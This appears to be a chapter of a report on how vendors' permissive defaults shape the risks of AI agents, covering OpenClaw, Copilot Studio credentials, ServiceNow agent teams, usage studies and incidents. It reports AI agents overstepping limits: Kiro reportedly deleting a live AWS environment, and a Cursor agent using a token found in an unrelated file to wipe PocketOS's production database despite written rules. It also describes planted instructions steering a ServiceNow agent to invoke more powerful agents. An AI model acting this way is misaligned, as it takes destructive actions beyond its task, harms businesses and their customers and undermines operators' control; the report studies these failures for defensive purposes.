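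Others may have copied an open setup from a hosting company. The setup in the quick-start guide from E2B, which rents out environments for running agents, opened the gateway to the network and turned off some of the control page's safety checks. It still required a login token, but users who didn't supply their own got `my-gateway-token`, the default printed in the guide. E2B recommended turning the checks back on after testing, but someone whose agent already works has little reason to return to the guide.

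A few exposures came from a software flaw rather than from settings that users had inherited or chosen. Tenable, another security company, described how the gateway mishandled connections that seemed to come from its own machine, which let outsiders get past the login. OpenClaw's documentation explains that if a user puts another web server in front of the gateway, every visitor's request arrives from that server and can look local. The user may have set a login and reasonably believed it was working.

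The scans didn't record how people had installed the program, so neither the 21,639 nor the 40,214 can be divided between these groups. Some users inherited the open setting and others chose it. For users of the Docker script, the script's default is enough to explain it.

### Later defaults and NemoClaw

By May 2026, OpenClaw had added an optional automatic review of commands, modelled on the one in Codex. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains that commands on the user's allowed list run at once and a second model examines the rest. That model can approve a low-risk command once, but it can't create a permanent rule, and anything doubtful goes to a person. OpenClaw called this the best choice for companies but kept the no-prompt default, saying it should protect people "without taking away operator choice". It said it would consider changing the default if the new mode proved useful.

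OpenClaw has also made approvals easier to manage for people who use them. Version 2026.8.1 added a list of the standing permissions held by scheduled jobs, showing each exact command and how often the job has used it. Users can withdraw a permission, and the job must then ask again. Before running an approved script, OpenClaw also checks that the script hasn't changed. In the refund example, an agent that rewrote `check_refunds.py` couldn't use the old approval to run the new version. The check doesn't cover other code that the script loads.

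OpenClaw's October documentation describes its defaults as conservative, which is fair for access to the agent. An ordinary installation accepts only local connections, most messaging channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of obeying the message, and only approved groups can use the agent. The defaults are looser about what the agent may do for someone who has access. They let an agent with messaging tools send messages across conversations and apps, so something it learns in a private chat could end up in a group.

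People who want tighter limits can run OpenClaw inside NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package that puts the agent in a sandbox. NemoClaw still trades some security for convenience. NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls* describes a compatibility setting that can turn off the check on which device is connecting. When NemoClaw applies this setting automatically on a local connection, the security audit lists it as an accepted finding. When NemoClaw runs on Windows Subsystem for Linux, the control page is open to the network by default, and the audit classifies this as remote exposure.

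OpenClaw had passed 300,000 stars by the time of Zhang and colleagues' paper, but stars measure interest, and many people who star a project never install it. There seem to be no comparable public figures for NemoClaw's users, and a direct comparison would be awkward anyway because everyone who runs NemoClaw also runs OpenClaw. The surge that Censys recorded came two months before the no-prompt default, so that default can't explain OpenClaw's initial success. Early users did get an agent with very broad access to their computer and accounts, and a sandbox they could ignore.

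## Company agents built in Copilot Studio and ServiceNow

People who install OpenClaw usually choose its settings, use it and bear the consequences themselves. In a large company, one employee may build an agent that hundreds of colleagues use and that is connected to data someone else has to protect. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build such agents. ServiceNow, which makes software for running IT support and other internal company services, offers its own agents under the name Now Assist.

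### How an employee builds an agent

Copilot Studio is meant for people who don't program, and Microsoft calls anyone who builds an agent with it a maker. Pluto Security, a company that tested the product by building agents and trying to mislead them, says a maker can put one together in an afternoon. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio*, by a company that sells access-control software, describes the parts. The maker's work goes roughly like this:

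1. Write instructions in ordinary language that explain what the agent is for.
2. Choose data sources, such as a folder of company documents, a customer database or a public website.
3. Add tools. Most are connectors, which are ready-made links to other services, and there are more than 1,000 of them. A maker can also connect a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to outside tools and data.
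4. Decide whether people must sign in to talk to the agent, and whose access rights it uses when it opens another system.
5. Publish the agent somewhere, such as Microsoft Teams or a web page, and choose who can use it.

Someone in sales or support can do all of this without asking the IT department. Pluto Security's *Securing Copilot Studio* says the design leaves most security decisions to the maker, and the settings are permissive across most of the product.

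### Microsoft's help-desk agent

In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten misconfigurations that its security researchers see in customers' agents. It opens with an invented example in which a support team member builds a help-desk agent with simple instructions and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool, so that it can look up customer information. The team member then decides that nobody needs to sign in, because the agent is "only" for internal use.

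Microsoft says that this agent has more than half of the ten risks, and several follow from the description. Without a sign-in, anyone who gets the link can ask about customers, and so can colleagues who have no reason to. The agent also can't identify who is asking, so it can't limit each person to the records they may see. For the same reason, its database connection will normally have to use the maker's access or another shared account.

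The MCP connection may bring in more tools than the maker wanted. According to Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*, adding a server turns on all its tools. If the maker wants only lookups but the database server can also change records, the help-desk agent can change them too until the maker turns off the "Allow all" switch and goes through the tools one by one. Lookups work whether or not the maker does this.

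Microsoft gives a cause for each of its ten misconfigurations, and they fall into four groups:

| Main cause | Misconfigurations |
|---|---|
| Default | Tools that run with the maker's credentials; MCP tools that nobody reviewed |
| Shortcut while building or testing | Sharing with the whole company; no sign-in; direct web requests that bypass the safer connectors; email to any recipient; passwords pasted into the agent |
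| Missing instructions | An agent that picks its own actions with little or no guidance |
| Neglect | Unused agents and connections; agents whose owner has left the company |

Some belong in more than one group. Makers also choose to use their own credentials for convenience during testing, and MCP tools can stay active long after anyone needs them. Microsoft lists an untouched default as one possible cause of the missing sign-in, but elsewhere in the same report it describes authentication as on by default.

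Five of the ten are mainly shortcuts, but the report gives no frequencies, so it doesn't show what share of problems shortcuts cause in practice. Nobody else seems to have published frequencies. Obsidian Security's *Maker Mode Security* (2026) puts the share of agents with excessive permissions at 90%, but that figure covers company software in general, and Obsidian sells protection against the problem. Most of these settings are visible only from inside a company's own account, so researchers can't count them by scanning the internet, as they could with open MongoDB databases. Microsoft could probably count them, since it supplies the searches that its customers use to find them.

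### A manager's agent and a junior employee

Maker credentials are the access rights of the person who built an agent. The agent uses them for everyone it serves. Suppose the shoe shop has grown into a small chain, and its operations manager builds an agent that tells staff their shifts. The shifts are in a staff database that also holds salaries and home addresses. The manager can open and edit everything in it, while a sales assistant can see only his own shifts.

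The manager adds a connector for the database, signs in with her own account and shares the agent with all the staff. The sales assistant asks the agent when he works on Saturday and gets the right answer. Then he asks what his colleagues earn. The agent queries the database under the manager's account, so the database allows the request.

| The sales assistant asks the agent to | With his own credentials | With the manager's credentials |
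|---|---|---|
| Show his shifts | Allowed, after he signs in | Allowed |
| Show his colleagues' salaries | Refused | Allowed |
| Move a colleague's shift | Refused | Allowed, if the agent has an editing tool |

He hasn't broken into anything. If he moves a shift, the database will probably record the change as the manager's. She could instruct the agent never to discuss salaries, but nothing outside the model would enforce that.

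One alternative is a separate account that can read the shift table and nothing else. The agent could use it for everybody, and no one would have to sign in to the database. But the manager probably can't create that account herself and would have to ask someone in IT and wait, whereas she can have the agent working that afternoon if she uses her own credentials.

Microsoft recommends maker credentials for low-risk uses, such as fetching a weather forecast or finding the support team's phone number for a postal code. It recommends the user's own sign-in when only certain people should see the data.

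### Which credentials are the default?

Sources disagree on whose credentials an agent uses by default. Microsoft's February report says that tools use the end user's credentials by default, but also says that author authentication, another name for maker credentials, is the default for certain tools. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at BeyondTrust, says that Copilot Studio defaults to the maker's credentials. Obsidian agrees with him. BeyondTrust's own article says only that this is "often" the default.

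According to the product documentation, whose credentials an agent uses by default depends on the tool. StackOne's *Best MCP gateway for Copilot Studio* cites a Microsoft page on adding tools to an agent, dated 29 January 2026, that gives end-user credentials as the default. The main exception is computer use, a tool that lets an agent operate a Windows machine by clicking and typing. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* lists maker-provided credentials as the default and describes them as suitable for agents that run on their own. It warns that if the maker shares an agent that uses these credentials, anyone using it can act with the maker's access on that machine.

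| Part of the agent | Default credentials | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in general, including MCP tools | End user's | January 2026 |
| Computer use | Maker's | Preview version, before May 2026 |
| Company documents in agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot | End user's | Undated |

The last row comes from Microsoft's guide to a simpler kind of agent. When this agent searches documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, it always uses the credentials of the person asking.

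The default for ordinary connectors may have changed in late 2025. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on a Microsoft help forum, Duffy (2026) described an agent connected to ServiceNow. A few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned Duffy that publishing would use "YOUR credentials", and Duffy had accepted. By 5 January the warning no longer appeared, and the agent was asking every colleague for their own ServiceNow login. So Maxwell-Stewart's statement may once have been right for connectors, and it fits computer use, but it is too broad for the whole product in 2026. Agents built under the earlier behaviour may still run with their makers' access.

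Computer use has a second permissive default. The agent can operate any website or application on the machine unless the maker lists the ones it may use. With a list, the agent can still open other sites and programs but can't act in them. An agent with the manager's credentials and no list could therefore use anything on that computer that her account can open, which may be far more than the one form she wanted filled in.

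### Why makers switch back to their own credentials

A safe default doesn't help if the maker has to change it to get the agent working. Duffy's colleagues had no ServiceNow accounts, so the agent didn't work for them with end-user credentials. Microsoft's first answer on the forum didn't solve the problem, but a co-worker then showed Duffy the setting for maker-provided credentials, which did. A moderator marked that solution as the recommended answer, so the next person who searches for the problem will find it at the top.

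Duffy had a reasonable case, because the access was read-only and, in Duffy's judgement, sufficient for the agent's purpose. But that judgement concerned ServiceNow's data, which other people in the company may be responsible for.

Another maker changed the setting without learning what was wrong. It Ain't Boring's *Copilot studio agent keeps asking you to connect to an MCP server* (2025) describes a developer whose test agent kept asking for a connection that already existed. The developer, who was working only with a test server, tried several times, added another connection and changed the login method. Then the developer switched to maker-provided credentials and "it just worked".

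Suppliers give similar advice. The set-up guide in Optrix's *Copilot Studio MCP Integration* says that customers might want to pick maker-provided credentials, and explains that the connection's security settings will then apply to every user. A customer who follows the guide gets a working agent on the first try.

Sometimes an agent can't use end-user credentials. Microsoft's advice on authentication lists places where users can't sign in to an agent's tools, including mobile apps and the demonstration websites that makers use for testing. An agent that runs every night has no user present to sign in. In these cases the maker has to supply credentials and isn't doing so to avoid work, but could still choose an account with narrower rights than their own.

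Only people with a problem post about it, so these cases don't show how many makers change the setting. They do show that warnings have limits. Copilot Studio warns makers who choose their own credentials or turn off the sign-in, and Microsoft says this makes the choice deliberate, but Duffy's choice already was. A warning helps a maker who didn't know whose access the agent would use, but a maker who wants colleagues to have that access will click through it.

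### The administrator's switch

Administrators can take the choice away from makers by forbidding maker credentials in any of the company's environments. Environments are separate areas, each with its own data and rules, that hold the company's agents. According to Microsoft's guide to this setting, both kinds of credentials are allowed by default. A customer who does nothing therefore goes on allowing maker credentials, whereas Microsoft's account defaults turned on multi-factor authentication for existing customers who did nothing.

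The switch is easy to use but disruptive. Once the administrator forbids maker credentials, every tool in every agent in that environment requires the user's own sign-in. The next person to ask the shoe chain's agent about Saturday's shifts gets a login prompt. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. So the administrator has to find out which agents depend on maker credentials before changing the setting, much as Snowflake's customers had to find every program that still logged in with a password.

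Microsoft postponed the general release of this control twice. HANDS ON tek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a notice that gives the release date as 19 September 2025. Microsoft moved the date to 30 October 2025 in a later notice and to 25 August 2026 in another, both republished by itelio. Administrators could use a preview version from September 2025. In all three notices, the block is off by default.

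A newer check could spare administrators some of this work. In a notice republished by itelio, Microsoft announced that Copilot Studio would stop makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as a maker's own credentials. The preview was due on 24 July 2026, and Microsoft's release plan scheduled the full version for September, with no action needed from customers. If the check works as described, the manager could build and use her agent alone, and would be stopped only when she tried to share it with the staff. This is better than stopping her on the first day of testing, when her credentials expose nothing to anyone else.

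On its September roadmap, Microsoft (2026) also listed a setting that makes an agent wait for human approval before using a particular tool, whatever the agent's instructions say. The maker chooses which tools require approval, and someone who left the database's editing tools on by accident is unlikely to require it for them.

### Agent teams in ServiceNow's Now Assist

A Now Assist agent that can't finish a job alone can find another agent and pass work to it, without anyone having built a workflow that connects the two. One agent might read support tickets, for example, while another can create and change records. This saves companies the work of planning every handover. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described three settings that make it possible, all of them on by default:

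- The language model behind the agents must support discovery, the ability to find other agents. Both of the models that customers could choose did.
- The agents must be in the same team. ServiceNow puts agents in one team automatically when a customer publishes them to the same place, such as its standard chat assistant.
- Each agent must be discoverable. Publishing an agent makes it so.

AppOmni says customers often don't realise that their agents form a team. Aaron Costello, who did the research, found that instructions planted in a record could lead a harmless-looking agent to use more powerful ones, even with ServiceNow's protection against such instructions switched on.

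Now Assist agents normally work with the access of whoever starts the conversation. That avoids the problem of the manager's shift agent, but it doesn't limit much when that person is an administrator, because every agent that joins the task then has an administrator's rights.

Costello first recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. A separate system setting can force all of an agent's tools to run without supervision if any one of them does. ServiceNow leaves this off by default, and Costello advises customers to keep it off. Costello also recommends splitting agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs, and monitoring what the agents do, for which AppOmni sells a product.

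Splitting one team of ten agents into five teams of two cuts the number of possible handovers from 90 to ten, because each agent can call on only one other instead of nine. But someone has to know which agents need each other, and if that person separates two that do, a handover that used to work automatically will fail. Supervised mode can also lead to approval fatigue.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly, but the three defaults were still in place when AppOmni published its findings. Clearer documentation mainly helps administrators who are already looking for the settings. The customers AppOmni describes are unlikely to look, because they don't know that their agents form a team.

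### Makers, administrators and security teams

Someone who sets up an agent and is also harmed by its accidents can at least weigh the inconvenience of limits against their benefit. At the shoe chain, the safer choice would mostly inconvenience the manager, who would have to wait for IT to create an account. If salaries leaked, most of the harm would fall on the staff and the company. She may never have thought about the risk, but even a maker in her position who understood it would have little reason to spend an extra day on the safer choice.

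Administrators can set rules for the whole company, but they don't know what each agent is for, and they get the complaints when one stops working. Microsoft describes a control, still in preview, that lets them require a proper sign-in for every agent. Published agents that don't comply stop answering until someone fixes them.

Microsoft says that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates an agent like the one for the help desk. They can find the agent afterwards with searches that Microsoft supplies, but the results don't show whether broad access was a mistake or a business need. Microsoft's first step for fixing an agent is therefore to ask its owner. If the owner has left, someone has to work out the agent's purpose from its configuration.

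This takes more time as agents multiply. Rencore's *Copilot Studio agent sprawl reaches critical mass* reports that companies with 5,000 or more users typically had over 1,000 agents within a year. Employees copy one another's agents, and nobody retires the old ones. Rencore sells software for managing agents, and its figures come from its own customers. If checking one agent and questioning its owner takes 15 minutes, 1,000 agents would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. The maker could have answered most of the same questions in a minute or two while building the agent. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) says that many organisations struggle to work out how many agents they have, who owns them and what data they access.

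Even a careful maker may be unable to check a shared agent. Pluto Security found that when several makers work on the same agent, any of them can add a smaller agent inside it whose instructions the others can't read with their ordinary permissions. Only people with more powerful roles can inspect all the parts.

Companies can also pay to enforce rules centrally. According to Simform, a consultancy, applying Microsoft's conditional access rules to agents requires an Agent 365 licence for every user, at a list price of 15 dollars a month, on top of another paid licence. For 500 employees, Agent 365 alone would cost 90,000 dollars a year. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* says these rules apply only when the agent runs in Teams. A company that publishes the same agent on its website must still rely on the connector settings.

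Strict rules could also drive employees to other tools. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey in which 29% of employees used AI agents at work that their employer hadn't approved. Restrictions may not have been the reason, since some of those employers may have offered no agent at all. But if an employee gives up on Copilot Studio and connects a private agent to company data, neither the administrator's switch nor the security team's searches will cover that agent.

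## Agents in production: their usual limits and two accidents

In Copilot Studio, one employee can lend their access rights to hundreds of colleagues in an afternoon. Engineering teams that build agents for production, where staff or customers use them for real work, tend to be more careful. Many give the agent a short task with steps in a fixed order and have a person check the result. But two accidents, at Amazon and at a small software company, began with credentials that allowed much more than the task required.

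### How builders limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and 306 survey responses from other builders, collected between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 responses about systems already in production or in a pilot with real users. Every question was optional, so most figures rest on fewer than 86 answers.

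Of 60 builders who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. With so few answers, the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80% among similar systems.

In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams said they fix the order of the work in advance. One agent that handles insurance claims always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. It works out how to do each check but can't change what the checks are. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox with automated tests on the results.

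Some teams also restrict what the agent can access. Six let it read but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses failures in a company's systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. Three teams keep the agent in a sandbox or simulation, and one puts a layer of simpler commands between the agent and the live systems. Another team gives the agent the same permissions as the person using it, which avoids the problem with maker credentials. That team still finds enforcing these permissions difficult, because the agent can get around the restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

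The builders set these limits mainly for reliability. They limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the model's plans were unpredictable and every step took time. Mistakes can also go unnoticed until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late, as with an AI agent handling insurance. The teams gave security lower priority than correctness and mostly got it as a by-product of designs such as read-only access.

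This helps to explain why these builders accept limits that other deployers avoid. Unlike most permission rules, a fixed workflow makes the agent work better from the first day. Waiting for a person is also less of a problem for these builders, since 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, whereas every prompt delays someone watching Claude Code work. Some limits were also there already. Five teams said that connecting to older systems, with their own security and compliance rules, restricted what the agent could do or where they could use it.

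However, limiting an agent's steps does not restrict its access, so an agent that must stop after three steps can still delete a database in the first. Of the roughly 29 systems whose builders answered a question about data, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Pan and colleagues give no figures on how closely the agents' credentials matched their tasks.

The sample also favours cautious deployments. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and companies with something embarrassing to hide could decline. The main results exclude agents that were too unpredictable to release. The version of the paper published at a 2026 conference uses the same 2025 data, so it can't show whether builders gave their agents more freedom as models improved. The team is now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would be better evidence than builders'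 own descriptions.

### Safeguards in a million tool calls

Anthropic can observe some of this behaviour directly, because other companies' software reaches Claude through its API. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, the company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude then classified each one using the instructions and conversation around it:

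- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, those that found nobody involved were nearly always right, but others identified a person who wasn't there. The figure also leaves out any review a customer does later, where Anthropic can't see it.

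The 80% is also a share of calls, not of deployers. A coding agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times, while a support agent that issues one refund counts once, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. One safeguard is also a weak standard, since an agent with an administrator's login and a single forbidden command could meet it.

Only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, but at that rate an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions daily. Most would be harmless, like the email, and some of the riskiest-looking calls in the sample were probably security tests.

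People were less involved in harder tasks. They appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give the agent more independence.

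### Trust among experienced Claude Code users

Anthropic tested the second idea on Claude Code, where it can follow the same account over many sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. For users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These figures predate the switch to automatic review and are roughly consistent with the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode in June 2026.

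Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks something or is stopped.

Anthropic takes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. Users seem to have seen the agent do well, so they now watch it work and step in when something goes wrong. If they only wanted to escape the prompts, most would probably have turned on automatic approval early, because the prompts are just as tedious in the tenth session as in the five-hundredth. They would also have little reason to interrupt the agent more often if they had stopped caring what it did. Anthropic's internal results also suggest growing trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number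 of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

But the interruptions are weaker evidence than they look. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt. Without prompts, the main way to stop it is to interrupt, so interruptions would rise whatever the reason for turning the prompts off. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, the most common reason, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

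The comparison may also be between different kinds of users. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the product more independence from the start. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may be users learning to set the product up the way they like.

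Fatigue also builds up with use. In later research on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which is long enough to become both confident in the agent and very tired of its prompts. Anthropic could separate the two effects by comparing users who had seen the same number of prompts but had very different success with the agent.

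Trust gained from experience can explain only part of the automatic approval. New users already approved everything automatically in a fifth of their sessions, before they had much experience with the product. If that fifth had other causes, and those causes didn't fade, experience accounts for at most about half of the automatic approval among experienced users.

Watching the agent also works only if the user can react in time.

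### Kiro and the AWS cost tool

An accident can show how far a credential reached and how much the damage cost, but it can't by itself show why someone granted the access or how many equally broad credentials never caused trouble.

In mid-December 2025, a disruption affected Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, in part of mainland China. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, it lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools got the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

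Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error, not AI. It said the cause was a misconfigured role (AWS's term for a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

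The two accounts disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was in use but calls this a coincidence. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer who only wanted to fix a problem might well not have deleted a live system. If the newspaper's sources are correct, the accident required both the broad role and the agent's poor choice.

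Amazon also points out that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. If so, either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had already let Kiro act without asking. Amazon's statements don't make clear which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was reviewing each step.

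A narrower role was almost certainly possible, since AWS sells a detailed permission system and presumably knows how to use it. Amazon hasn't explained who set up the role or what it was for, so it is unclear how much work narrowing it would have taken. The phrase "broader than expected" suggests that nobody chose that much access for this job. The engineer may have inherited the role without knowing what it allowed. Requiring a second person's approval was a simpler protection, and engineers already used it for ordinary changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

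The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon's shopping site had separate outages in March 2026. Amazon says that only one of them involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the tool's own access did not contribute to that outage.

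### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The main source is the founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, in which Crane identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

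The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had made the token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to its services. In nine seconds, a single request to Railway wiped the live database and, it seemed, the backups stored with it.

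Railway confirms most of this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, writes that the token was "account scoped", which gave it access to everything in the account. But he and Crane disagree about whether there was an alternative. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that every one of them is "effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed. The company's documentation, Railway's *Public API*, lists three that customers can create for themselves:

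| Token | What it can reach | How to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Select "No workspace" on the account's token page |
| Workspace | One workspace, which can hold several projects | Select that workspace on the same page |
| Project | One environment in one project, such as staging | Use the token page in the project's own settings |

The documentation is more recent than the accident, but project tokens weren't new. About two years earlier, a user named pascal asked on Railway's forum, in *API key with restricted scope?*, whether project tokens worked with the same API, and was told they did.

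Creating a narrower token would have meant choosing a different menu option or visiting a different page, perhaps a minute's work for someone who knew the options. The hard part was knowing there was a choice. Crane says nothing warned him how much the token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the right option wasn't obvious and that "the path of least resistance" gave the token too much access.

A narrower token might not have saved the database, though. According to Railway's documentation, a token can be limited to a particular environment but not to particular actions. If the custom domains led to PocketOS's live service, as customers' domains normally do, Crane needed a token for the live environment, and that token could presumably have deleted the live volume too. So Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited at all, but he seems to be right that he couldn't have made one that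 only managed domains.

Other limits would have been more useful. PocketOS could have kept the token off any machine where the agent worked. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the request from reaching Railway. Codex has no network access by default, so it would have had to ask before sending the request. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, but does describe written rules against destructive actions, which the agent broke. When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had violated, which is the "confession" in the title of Crane's post. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything, but it confirms that the rules were there and didn't stop the agent. Crane concludes that the token system and the API have to enforce such rules.

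PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps separate backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. The rental firms had no say over the token or the agent, yet much of the disruption fell on them. So even if PocketOS had known the danger, it would have had less reason to limit the token than the full harm from the accident suggests.

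Railway's first fix works whichever token the deployer chooses. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API erased them at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Under the decision rule, this makes an accidental deletion much less damaging without adding any configuration work. It also slightly weakens the case for limiting tokens, because the deployer has less to lose. But the delay can't reverse a leak, such as when an agent uses a broad token to copy a customer list and send it to a stranger.

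Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known how much access it gave. He was writing during a crisis and had already contacted a lawyer, and Railway had other customers to reassure, so both had reasons to shift the blame. But both agree that an ordinary user following Railway's process could end up with far too much access without noticing. That fits ignorance and an easy default much better than a deliberate decision to skip the work of configuring limits. Railway now advises customers to choose the narrowest token that will do the job, and Abdelwahab promised to reconsider how the page presents the options. If the page changes, Railway could compare the tokens customers create before and after to find out how many wanted broad access in the first place.

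## Whether safe defaults win customers

Vendors have a commercial reason to leave access broad, as Railway did with its account tokens, because new customers get the product working sooner. They also have a reason to tighten it, because a customer who loses a database may leave.

A safe default can help a product on one measure of commercial success and hurt it on another. These measures include adoption, retention, revenue, and how much more customers will pay for the product than for a competing one. For example, an agent that asks before every purchase might attract nervous users but lose some sales at the approval screen.

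The best test of whether safe defaults win customers would be to sell the same agent to two similar groups of customers, with different defaults for each group. None of the 2026 figures for Claude Code's auto mode, OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse comes from such a test, and most measure adoption or output.

### Why flexible products might sell better

A buyer can see in an afternoon what an agent can do, but even a year without an accident is weak evidence that it is safe.

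In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson applied a well-known argument about used cars to security software. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so people with good cars stop selling. Buyers of security software have the same problem, since any vendor can call its product secure. An agent company may spend a year on a better sandbox and find that a rival advertises the same security.

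Anderson also argued that vendors act rationally when they ship early and fix security later. In many software markets, the first product to become popular keeps its customers because it is hard to leave. This argument partly applies to agents. Someone trying out an agent has connected few accounts and can switch to a rival after one blocked task. After a year, the agent may be adapted to their habits and have access to a dozen services, so the vendor can tighten the defaults with less fear of losing the customer. Snowflake had this advantage when it imposed multi-factor authentication (MFA), but its customers still got it to move the deadlines.

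The third reason is that other people bear part of the loss. Suppose the shoe shop is choosing between two refund agents at the same price. The flexible one handles more cases and saves 2,000 dollars a year more in staff time. The restricted one reduces the average yearly cost of accidents by 3,000 dollars. If the shop would bear all of that cost and believes the vendor's figure, it buys the restricted agent. If customers would bear half, the restricted agent saves the shop only 1,500 dollars, so the shop buys the flexible one. It does the same if it would bear the whole cost but expects only half the reduction the vendor claims. In both cases, the vendor of the restricted agent would have to charge at least 500 dollars a year less to get the sale.

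### Why safe defaults might sell better

A safe default can also save the buyer work, which the buyer notices straight away. If the flexible agent needs 1,000 dollars' worth of configuration and the restricted one needs none, the restricted agent is worth 2,500 dollars to the shop in either of those cases, and the shop chooses it. But a shop that would have left the flexible agent open saves nothing. Safe defaults should therefore appeal most to customers who were already careful, and much less to those who need them most.

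People who use an agent at work often need someone else's permission to install it. A security team benefits little from the extra capability of a flexible agent but gets blamed for accidents, so it has good reason to prefer a restricted one. If the team rejects the flexible agent, the vendor can't sell it to that company, even if the engineers like it.

Accidents can be expensive for vendors too, depending on who pays. Anderson compared how American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks generally had to refund the customer unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could usually put the burden of proof on the customer. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, which Anderson attributed to staff growing careless because they didn't have to take complaints seriously. By the same reasoning, an agent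 vendor that has to compensate customers will put more effort into its defaults than one whose terms of service make customers bear the loss.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is more restrictive than bypass mode but less restrictive than the permission prompts it replaced. Its customers got fewer interruptions and kept some protection, so their satisfaction is little evidence of demand for a strict default.

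Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode users on its business plans, Team and Enterprise, shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The company didn't explain how it made the comparison, such as whether it was with the users' colleagues or with their own earlier work.

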